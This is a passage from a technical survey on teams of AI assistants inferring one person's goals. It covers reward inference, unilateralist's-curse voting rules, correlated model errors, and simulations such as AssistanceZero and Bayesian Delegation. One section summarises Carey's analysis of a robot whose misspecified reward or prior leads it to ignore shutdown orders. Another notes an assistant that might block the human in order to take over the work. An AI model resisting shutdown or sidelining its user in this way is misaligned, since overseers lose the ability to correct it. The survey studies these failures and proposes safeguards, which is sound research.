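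Simulations by Malik and colleagues, which paired one robot at a time with a human, fit this account. When a rational human followed the CIRL solution, three of the four robots tested always prepared the right recipe. The fourth, which expected an error-prone human who acts as if alone, did so 75% of the time. When the human did act that way, the fourth robot did best, preparing the right recipe 48% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for the others. Since the best robot depends on how the human behaves, two careful designers could reasonably choose different ones.

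The designers also cannot choose a model just by checking which one predicts people better, because the better predictor can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations and two models of the human. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does. But when the models are used to infer goals from that behaviour, the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, while the second gives them a higher probability, 4/27.

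Robots' models can also differ in how they assume the human plans and which options they assume she had. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who walks to a nearby reward and ignores a distant one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better, while one that knows she looks only a few steps ahead does not draw this conclusion. In the simulations, using the wrong type of model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about the human's options. It found that, in the most extreme case, such a robot takes her choice for the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

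Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the human can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so two robots whose models are both nearly right must infer similar rewards.

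### The same data, different values

Robots trained on the same data may learn different rewards. Evidence for this comes from reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

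Reward models can differ even when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and the same frozen base. The variance of their scores for a given answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of that variance may be harmless, since two models can use different scales and still rank every pair of answers the same way.

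### When the robots no longer share a payoff

Robots with different beliefs about θ expect different rewards from the same joint action. If each robot maximizes the reward it expects, the game no longer has a common payoff, and the coordinator has no single reward to maximize.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, offer a way to measure the damage. In a delegation game, each of n people (the principals) hands her decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. A principal may lose out because her agent fails to act on her preferences, a problem of control, or because the agents work badly together, a problem of cooperation. Both depend on alignment (whether the players want the same things) and on capability (how well they pursue them), which gives four measures, each between 0 and 1:

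- **Individual alignment** is 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where û is the principal's utility function and u her agent's, after a rescaling that leaves only their preferences. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- **Individual capability** is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of its attainable utility that the agent misses, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is 1 minus the average distance between each agent's utility and the group's total, with more weight on agents whose preferences are stronger.
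- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best joint outcome. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Their main theorem limits the shortfall, the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had and what they get:

shortfall ≤ C · (individual misalignment) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

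Here w* is the agents' best average welfare, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium if they are perfectly rational, and w_ε is their welfare in the worst equilibrium given the mistakes they actually make. CC is collective capability, the factor C depends on how strong the principals' preferences are, and r converts the agents' scale of utility into the principals'. The remainder R is zero if the agents all agree, or if the conversion is the same for every pair. The first term is therefore the welfare lost because the agents have the wrong goals, and the bracket is the welfare lost through individual mistakes and poor teamwork. A companion result uses collective alignment to bound the gap between the best achievable outcome and an ideal in which everyone gets her favourite outcome at once.

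Sourbut and colleagues tested this on random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which are small enough to make coordination easy. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from samples of play, because an observer who sees only what the agents did cannot tell how much better they could have done.

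The theory assumes that each principal has one agent and takes no actions. A single human with n robots fits if each robot serves an identical copy of her and her actions are held fixed. The copies agree perfectly, so the ideal outcome is achievable. If every robot is perfectly aligned with her, the robots also agree with one another, and only the bracketed expression remains. Failing to settle roles, for example, is a loss of collective capability. With several principals, even perfectly controlled and rational agents can face a game whose only equilibrium is nearly the worst outcome for everyone. This cannot happen with one principal and aligned robots because the best joint action is always an equilibrium, although the robots may still end up in a worse one.

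However, the robots can fail if one of them has learned the wrong goal. Suppose two robots must both add items for the same meal, and the human wants meal A, but robot 2 has learned meal B. Under the distance measure from the paper's experiments, robot 1's individual alignment is 1, while robot 2's individual alignment and the pair's collective alignment are both 0.18. If each robot adds an item for the meal it has learned, they complete neither meal.

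With better teamwork, the robots would complete a meal, but it might be the wrong one, because A and B give the pair the same total utility. If there are three robots and two have learned A, then A has the higher total utility. A team with good collective capability can therefore outvote a mistaken member if most of its members are right.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions need only one robot. If a robot clears a document off a desk by mistake, the human can put it back, and the robots learn from that. If it shreds the document, the correction comes too late to save it.

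Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed groups in which any member can act alone for what it believes is the common good. The decision falls to whichever member judges the action most favourably, so the group acts too often even if no member is selfish or biased. If each of N agents wrongly approves an unwanted action with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is

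1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For ten robots with a 5% error rate this is 40%.

A sophisticated agent can correct for the unilateralist's curse without communicating. It considers what the action would be worth given that nobody else wants to take it, and so requires a higher estimate before acting. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values and the errors in the agents' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, also argues that the curse depends on how the agents reason and is not a general flaw of collective action. An optimal joint policy for a team of robots would include these higher thresholds. But to compute them, each robot has to know how many others there are, how their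 estimates err and what thresholds they use. Robots with different models of the human may not know this.

The 40% figure also depends on the robots' errors being independent. If all ten robots run the same software and make the same mistakes, they behave like one robot, and the figure falls to 5%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimated how strongly errors were correlated across 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the median was close to 1.

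The table applies their basic model to ten robots. Each wrongly approves 5% of unwanted actions and wrongly rejects 5% of wanted ones. The percentages are illustrative.

| Rule | Unwanted action goes ahead: independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Wanted action blocked: independent errors | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any robot may act | 40% | 22% | almost never | 0.1% |
| One appointed robot decides | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
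| At least six must approve | almost never | 1.7% | under 0.01% | 2.7% |
| Any robot may veto | almost never | 0.1% | 40% | 22% |

Correlation makes it safer to let any robot act and makes voting less effective. Adding voters would hardly help, because in Li and Hai's model even an unlimited number of robots with these error rates would wrongly approve 1.7% of unwanted actions by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar limit in practice, with a panel of nine AI judges carrying about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so using more accurate robots may not solve the problem. None of these studies asked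 models to judge what a particular person wants, and the correlation could be higher or lower on that task.

### Voting, vetoes and asking the human

Giving each robot a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because a single mistaken robot can then block what the human wants. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. A veto suits actions that do great harm when wrong but can be delayed with little harm.

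The rules also differ in how long they take. An appointed robot decides at once. A vote takes a round of messages but can end as soon as six robots approve or five object. A veto requires an answer from all ten before anyone acts, so one slow or broken robot holds up the team. Asking the human can take minutes or days, and she has to answer ten questions instead of one unless the robots agree on a single question.

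Whether the robots should wait for her answer depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose half the possible actions are unwanted, a wanted action has a value of 1, and an unwanted one has a value of −100. If the errors are independent, an action that wins a majority is unwanted about three times in a million, and the robots should act without asking her. If the correlation is 0.6, it is unwanted 1.7% of the time. The expected loss is then 1.7, which is more than a wanted action is worth, so the robots should ask her even if the delay destroys most of the action's value. If an unwanted action has a value of only −10, the expected loss is 0.17, and the robots should ask only when the delay loses less than that.

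A stricter vote is another option. Li and Hai compared simple majorities with thresholds based on the loss from each kind of mistake. On held-out items, these thresholds cut the average loss by 13%, and also allowing for correlation brought the reduction to 16%. They warn that unanimity can be weak evidence if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because all ten robots may then approve a bad proposal after being misled by the same feature.

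### A robot that stops deferring

Asking the human helps only if the robots act on her answer. Earlier work on CIRL had shown that a robot unsure of the reward has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence about what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this reason can vanish if the robot's model contains an error.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with equal probability, while a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed the sign of the penalty in the robot's reward function, so the robot expects 54 where the human would lose 50. This faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it believes about θ. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average by 2.5, more than the other games can make up.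 Adding an option to shut down changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to use it. If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey an order to shut down, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which she could give that order.

Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the robot has the correct reward function and the human orders a shutdown, which is worth 0. The robot assumes that 1% of the time she picks at random between "continue" and "shut down", so her order multiplies its odds that θ = 1 by 199. The robot still prefers to continue if its new belief that θ = 1 is below 1/26, which happens when its prior was below about 1 in 5,000. A second order would change the robot's mind if it treated her errors as independent. A robot whose prior is exactly zero would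 never obey, however many times she repeated the order.

When any robot can take the harmful action alone, one such robot is enough to cause the harm, even if the others shut down as ordered. If each of ten robots independently has a 10% chance of Carey's fault, the chance that at least one has it is 65%. Requiring six of the ten robots to approve an action prevents a lone faulty robot from taking it, though that robot can still ruin any task that needs its contribution. The vote gives no protection if all ten robots share the faulty software, since all ten will approve.

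As a remedy, Carey proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system. The module would be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the robot would have no incentive to remove or avoid it. In a team, every robot that can do irreversible harm would need one, including those that have always obeyed.

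## Simulations: artificial teams and large assistance games

A simulation of the full problem needs at least one human who knows the goal and two robots that must infer it while coordinating with each other. Published simulations cover parts of this. In some, several agents divide up the work toward a goal they all know. In others, a single assistant helps with a goal that only the human knows.

### Cooks who all know the recipe

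In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) simulated teams of two or three cooks. Every cook knows the recipe, sees the whole kitchen and receives the same reward, so the game has no hidden θ. But the cooks cannot communicate, so each has to infer from the others' movements which part of the recipe they are working on.

The kitchens are grids based on the video game *Overcooked*. The cooks move simultaneously, block one another and can carry only one object each. Every recipe consists of subtasks that bring two things together, such as a tomato and a knife. The simplest recipe is a plate of chopped tomato, and the next adds chopped lettuce as a separate dish. The third is a salad with both on one plate, which the cooks can assemble in three orders. One kitchen is open, one has a narrow gap in the middle, and one has a counter all the way across, so the cooks have to pass food over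 it.

The method, Bayesian Delegation, gives each cook a belief about who is doing what. With two cooks and two subtasks, there are four possible allocations: two in which the cooks split the subtasks and two in which they work on the same one. With k subtasks and n cooks, there are kⁿ. The method has three stages:

1. **Prior.** The cook rules out subtasks that cannot start yet, such as plating a tomato that nobody has chopped. Among the remaining allocations, those with quicker subtasks get a higher probability. The cook resets this prior whenever the set of available subtasks changes.
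2. **Update.** After each step, the cook applies Bayes' rule to everyone's actions. If an allocation gives cook i a certain subtask, the probability of cook i's action a is proportional to exp(β · Q(a)), where Q(a) is the expected future reward of a for that subtask. This is called inverse planning, because the cook has to plan each subtask to find out which actions would serve it.
3. **Action.** The cook picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part in it.

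For example, suppose a cook stands midway between a tomato to the west and a lettuce to the east, and steps west. Each move in the simulation carries a penalty of 1.1, so a cook that wanted the lettuce would incur an extra penalty of 2.2 by stepping west and back. With β = 1.3, the value in the experiments, the step is e^(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17, times as probable if the cook wants the tomato as if it wants the lettuce. An observer that started with even odds is now 95% sure that the cook wants the tomato.

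If the chosen allocation gives two cooks different subtasks, each predicts the other's path as if everyone else stood still, and plans around it. If they share a subtask, each cook plans for both as if a central planner controlled them, then carries out its own half of the plan. Through this joint planning, the cooks find that they can pass food across the counter.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones. "Uniform prior" starts with equal probabilities for all allocations, and "fixed beliefs" never updates the prior. "Divide and conquer" rules out shared subtasks, and "greedy" does whichever subtask it can finish soonest. They averaged the results over the nine combinations of recipe and kitchen, with a limit of 100 steps.

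| Method | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Subtasks completed, two cooks | Subtasks completed, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 96% |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 92% |
| Uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 91% |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 67% |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 62% |

With two cooks, most of the benefit came from the prior. Updating it saved only 2.3 steps, which is within the statistical error. With three cooks, updating the prior saved 6.8 steps, so watching the others became more useful as the kitchen got more crowded. Adding the third cook did not make the team noticeably faster, whereas it slowed the team down with most of the other methods.

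The cooks also worked with partners that used a different method. A greedy cook and a Bayesian Delegation cook together took 58.9 steps, while two greedy cooks took 71.1. But averaged over all unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation and the uniform prior performed about the same, at 48.3 and 48.8 steps.

To compare the method with human judgment, Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of the 45 who had understood the instructions. The participants watched six short scenes of two cooks and rated how likely each allocation was. Their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the beliefs of Bayesian Delegation, at 0.69 with each of the two methods that lack its prior or its updates, and at 0.17 with the greedy method. In the journal version of *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose β to maximize the correlation, so 0.78 may slightly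 overstate the agreement. The participants only watched the cooks, so the experiment does not test whether a person could work with them.

A designer could turn this into a CIRL game by hiding the recipe from the robots and extending their beliefs to combinations of recipe and allocation. With three recipes, four subtasks, one human and three robots, there would be 3 · 4⁴ = 768 combinations. The belief update would also have to change, because every cook's actions are evidence about the allocation, but in the shared view only the human's actions are evidence about the recipe.

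### An assistant that does not know the house

Laidlaw and colleagues simulated the other half of the problem, with one human, one assistant and a goal that only the human knows. The two build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house. The assistant cannot see the blueprint, but it sees the blocks in place and the human's actions. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, whichever player makes it. This game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games, including the cooking games of Malik and colleagues, had fewer than 20.

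With a fixed model of the human, the assistant's task is a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, and the human's actions added noise to the shared reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

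Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, a probability for each type of block.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

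The goal head handles the huge number of possible houses with only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because that reward depends on a single cell.

The assistant plans with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game. An assistant can't, because it knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks she wants. The search therefore uses the network's predictions:

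1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those with a high estimated value, a high probability from the policy head and few earlier visits.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out the next state.
3. It calculates the expected reward of the two actions, using the probabilities from the goal head.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined. It takes the value head's estimate there and uses it to update the values of the actions that led to it.

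During training, the assistant plays many games using this search. Laidlaw and colleagues then adjust the network so that its policy head matches the search's choices and its other heads match the rewards, houses and human actions that occurred. The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO comes from better training rather than extra computation during the game.

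The table combines two sets of tests on houses that were not in the training data. "Human actions" counts the blocks that the simulated human placed or broke.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
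| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two imitating assistants correspond to common ways of training language models, and neither helped much. One learned to predict what a builder does next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other received further training on recordings of a skilled human assistant.

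The choice of simulated human made a large difference to how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans, partly from 18 recorded games in which five people built houses, half the time with a human assistant. After ten minutes alone, real people had completed 80% of the house on average. A model trained purely to maximize reward completed 100% in that time, and one that only imitated the recordings completed 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and also predicted people's actions fairly well. When each assistant played with all eight simulated humans, those trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximizing humans did worst.

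Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the assistant that had imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and participants knew nothing about the assistants. They used significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human player. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed several participants. When it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

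### What a second assistant would change

Laidlaw and colleagues tested only one assistant at a time. As an illustration, the table shows what adding a second assistant would change in AssistanceZero.

| Component | If the assistants share a view | If each has a private view |
|---|---|---|
| Goal head | Unchanged, and one prediction serves both | A separate prediction for each assistant |
| Human-action head | Has to predict how she acts with two assistants | Also has to allow for what she has seen of each |
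| Policy head | Chooses a pair of actions | A separate policy for each assistant |
| Prediction of the other assistant | Unnecessary if both follow one agreed policy | A fifth head |
| Tree search | Each step combines three players' actions | Also has to sample what the other assistant may have seen |

The policy head would grow the most. One assistant has more than 20,000 actions, so two have over 400 million pairs of actions. Most pairs are impossible at any given moment, but a designer would still need to split the choice, for example by having the network choose the first assistant's action and then the second's.

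Reward estimation in the search would also need care. AssistanceZero scores a block the human places using its belief *after* seeing her place it, because her choice is evidence about the house. It scores its own block using its belief *before* the action, because its own choice gives it no new evidence. In the shared view, the search could score the second assistant's blocks like its own. In the private view, the second assistant may have placed a block because it saw something the first one missed, so the search should score that block like the human's. In either view, the assistants' rewards cannot be cleanly separated if both try to fill the same cell.

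Training is also harder, because fixing the human's policy produces a POMDP only if no other player is still learning. A designer could train both assistants as one combined robot, or alternate between them, training one while keeping the other fixed. Alternating can get stuck at a suboptimal joint policy.

### When the robot also has a private target

In a CIRL game, only the human starts with private information about the goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) studies a building task in which the robot has some too. The human and robot take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and they succeed if they use every piece and match both pictures. They see each other's moves and can talk.

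The task is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, and the robot keeps a belief about the human's picture. Updating this belief by inverse planning could mean solving a planning problem for every candidate picture. Mangalindan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, instead. For each candidate picture, the model lists moves that a person with that target might make, then assesses how well those moves match what the human has done. The robot uses the result as an approximate likelihood.

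The language model also chooses a subgoal and proposes a move toward it. An ordinary program checks whether the move is physically possible, for example whether something would support the piece. If it isn't, the language model is told why and tries again.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. One was the full system, one used the same language model without the belief about the human's picture, and one followed a policy trained by reinforcement learning with an artificial partner.

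| Robot | Average turns | Participants who finished | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with belief | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without belief | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Before the experiment, the average trust score was 68.6. Four of the five participants gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration after eight to fourteen turns, so its average of 10.2 is not a completion time. The robot's average belief in the correct picture started at 25%, with four candidates, and rose after both updates. With only five participants, the small advantage of the full system over the one without a belief is suggestive at best.

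A second robot with its own picture would have to infer both the human's picture and the first robot's. If the robots used different language models, they would also have different models of the human.

### Near misses with several robots

Other simulations and robot studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to combining several assistants with one hidden human goal, but each leaves out part of the problem.

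In *HI-GVF* (2025), one person guides a group of robots by steering one of them. The robots pass her intention from neighbour to neighbour and blend it with their own plans. She supplies the intention directly through the controls, so the robots do not have to infer a goal from her behaviour.

*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) is a closer match, with a human operator, a ground robot and a drone on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The drone is meant to work out what the operator is trying to do and offer suitable support. So far the platform records the data needed for this, but Bayesian inference of the operator's intent is still in development.

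Studies of inferring hidden goals tend to use one robot. *MindZero* (2026) trains a single helper that watches a person in a simulated apartment and updates its estimate of which objects she needs, how many and where they should go. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), one robot plays hide-and-seek against a hider whose strategy it has to infer. If two robots tried to get a person to reveal her goal, they would also have to decide which of them should do it, or both might test her at once.

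The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same gap. It describes a system in which a robot predicts which object a person is reaching for from her head and hand movements, and notes that the system has no way to handle conflicting estimates from different robots. It also describes shared mental models, which Scheutz and colleagues have proposed but only partly implemented. In these, a correction given to one robot updates the others, but the survey warns that such sharing could also spread a robot's mistakes.

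### How simulated humans differ from people

Researchers know a simulated human's θ, so they can check exactly what the robots have inferred about it. They can also run thousands of games under controlled conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 houses with a simulated human, while each of their 16 human participants built one house.

But tests with a simulated partner can rank robots in the wrong order. Mangalindan and colleagues also ran ten games for each of three artificial pairs. Two reinforcement-learning agents succeeded every time, in an average of five turns, while two language-model agents succeeded 60% of the time. With real people, the language-model agent did better than the reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agents had trained together and probably relied on conventions that no person knew. The mixed pair, with one agent of each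 kind, failed all ten games, which was a better indication of what would happen with people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) supports this use of unfamiliar partners. It trained chat assistants with simulated users and then had people compare them. The assistants' performance dropped with people, and testing them with simulators they had not trained with reproduced that drop. *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives one reason for such losses, finding that agents in the original *Overcooked* benchmark do badly with unfamiliar partners mostly because these partners lead them into situations that never came up in training.

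Simulated people also tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real participants with 31 language models playing the user on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely became frustrated or ambiguous, and gave more positive feedback. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 people in a cooking simulator. The simulated users made similar kinds of mistakes but spoke to the assistant much more often.

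A simulated human who signals more often than a real person would distort results more for a team than for a single robot. In the kitchen game with readings that are 80% accurate, suppose the simulated human signals three times and a real person only once. A single robot that cooks the whole meal succeeds 89.6% of the time in simulation and 80% with the person. Five silent robots that each follow their own readings succeed 58% of the time in simulation but only 33% with the person. Always making meal A would succeed half the time, so the simulation would lead the designer to have the five robots follow their readings, even though always making meal A works better with the person.

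Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated humans on recordings that contain at most one assistant. These recordings don't show how a person divides her attention between two assistants, or whether she corrects both when they make the same mistake. To simulate a person working with a team of assistants, a designer would first have to record people working with such teams.

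## Recorded demonstrations: learning a reward from teams

A designer can use multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (multi-agent IRL) to try to infer team members' goals from recordings of them at work. The method searches for reward functions that jointly explain every member's actions in the states the team passed through.

A learner that has only recordings is at a disadvantage compared with the robot in a CIRL game. The recorded team was not trying to teach it. It cannot ask for another example, and it learns little about situations the team never reached. The team members may also have wanted different things, whereas all players in a CIRL game share one reward.

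### A reward for each member

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) introduced the problem in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example has traffic signals at four junctions, two of them near a highway. Each signal serves the traffic at its own junction, and what suits one junction may cause a jam at the next. The method learns a reward function Rᵢ for each signal, and a central controller then chooses all the signals' actions to maximize

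w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + w₄R₄,

where larger weights can favour the junctions near the highway. The controller has a single objective, but the designer assembles it from four rewards and has to choose the weights. A CIRL game needs no such weights.

In the traffic test, the controller matched and sometimes outperformed the expert it had learned from. A learner that only copied the expert's actions could not have improved on them. It is unclear whether the recorded signals were coordinated. The full paper describes their behaviour as uncoordinated, while the short version assumes that a central mediator was already directing them. This matters because a signal under a mediator may turn red to help another junction, and a learner could wrongly infer that turning red serves the signal's own objective.

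Many later methods assume that the recorded teammates knew one another's rewards. People who have just met do not. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, therefore model teammates who infer one another's goals as they work. Their method, MIRL-ToM, has two stages:

1. **Model inference.** The designer lists some baseline profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. The method goes through the recording step by step and uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about each member's profile, as a CIRL robot does for θ. The result estimates what the others could have concluded about that member at each moment.
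2. **Reward learning.** The method guesses a member's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as searching a room or evacuating a victim. It simulates that member alongside teammates who behave according to the beliefs from the first stage. If a feature occurs more often in the recording than in the simulation, the method raises its weight, and if less often, it lowers it. It repeats this until the weights settle.

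The profiles serve only to predict the teammates, so the second stage can arrive at a reward that is not on the list.

The test was a simulated rescue by a Medic and an Explorer. Both can search for victims, but only the Medic can treat them or call for help, and both must be in the same place to evacuate anyone. Wu and colleagues generated 16 recordings of 25 steps each from artificial agents, so they knew the true rewards. The table shows what the method learned about the Explorer under different assumptions about the Medic. The last column is the sum of the differences between how often each feature occurred in the recordings and how often it occurred when the Explorer followed the learned weights.

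| Assumption about the Medic | Weight on going to a caller | Weight on searching | Weight on evacuating | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True weights of the Explorer) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Has its true reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| True, opposite or random | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-focused or social | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| Always has the opposite reward | did not settle | did not settle | did not settle | – |

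Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline profiles matters most. The learner failed when it was certain that the Medic's reward was the opposite of the true one. When the opposite reward was one of three candidates, the learner's belief in it soon fell close to zero and the weights settled. The candidates did not need to include the true reward, as long as one of them was reasonably close to it.

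The table also shows how little behaviour can reveal about a reward. The weight on going to a caller ranges from 0.01 to 0.62, yet the Explorer behaves much the same throughout. Random variation between runs produces a difference of 2.25 even with the true weights. These rewards are interchangeable for a robot that only has to reproduce the rescue, but not for one that has to decide whether to abandon a search when someone calls.

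Members of a team can also have partly conflicting goals, like drivers who all want to cross a junction first without crashing. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, developed MAMQL for such cases. Four cars that can each slow down, hold their speed or accelerate have 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. Instead of estimating a value for each of these, MAMQL gives every car a critic that averages over what the others are likely to do:

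Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

Each critic then has three values per state. If the other cars' policies are fixed, finding a critic that explains one car's recorded behaviour is a single-agent problem. MAMQL alternates between solving these problems for each car as all the policies improve, then searches for rewards consistent with the critics.

The table gives average rewards in three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents can each collect gems of their own colour or cooperate to collect more valuable purple ones. MA-AIRL is an earlier method from *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019). IQ-Learn is a single-agent method that Haynam and colleagues extended to several agents.

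| Task | Expert | MAMQL | Extended IQ-Learn | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (per agent) | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 2.04 |
| *Overcooked* | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 0.01 |
| Four cars at a junction | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the expert in two tasks but earned only about half the expert's reward in *Overcooked*, the one task in which the agents share every reward. Haynam and colleagues expect the separate rewards it learns for the agents to become nearly identical when a team is fully cooperative. For robots that serve one person, even a small difference between these rewards would be an error. All the experts were artificial agents, and people may make mistakes that the method's model of noisy choice does not cover.

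### One reward for the whole team

*Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) learns a single reward function from the start, using recordings of two people working together. The reward explains what both people did, and a robot then takes one person's place. Each agent fully observes its own part of the state but not its partner's, and the two parts together make up the whole state.

Training repeats four steps:

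1. The current policies, one per agent, carry out the task in simulation.
2. A neural network called the discriminator receives samples from the recordings and from the simulation and learns to tell them apart. It outputs D, the probability that a sample came from the recordings.
3. The reward for that sample becomes log D − log(1 − D). This is 0 when the discriminator cannot tell, about 2.2 when it is 90% sure that the sample is human, and negative when it thinks the sample is simulated.
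4. Reinforcement learning adjusts both policies to earn more of this reward. A central critic, which sees the whole state, judges how well the pair is doing, but each policy receives only what its own agent can observe.

In the first test, a simulated robot arm fed a patient who moved toward the spoon. The recordings came from trained artificial agents. Suresh and colleagues then added a small error to the patient's observed position, as a real camera would. Their comparison included Co-GAIL, which learns to imitate a pair of agents without learning a separate policy for each agent based on what it can see.

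| Method | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
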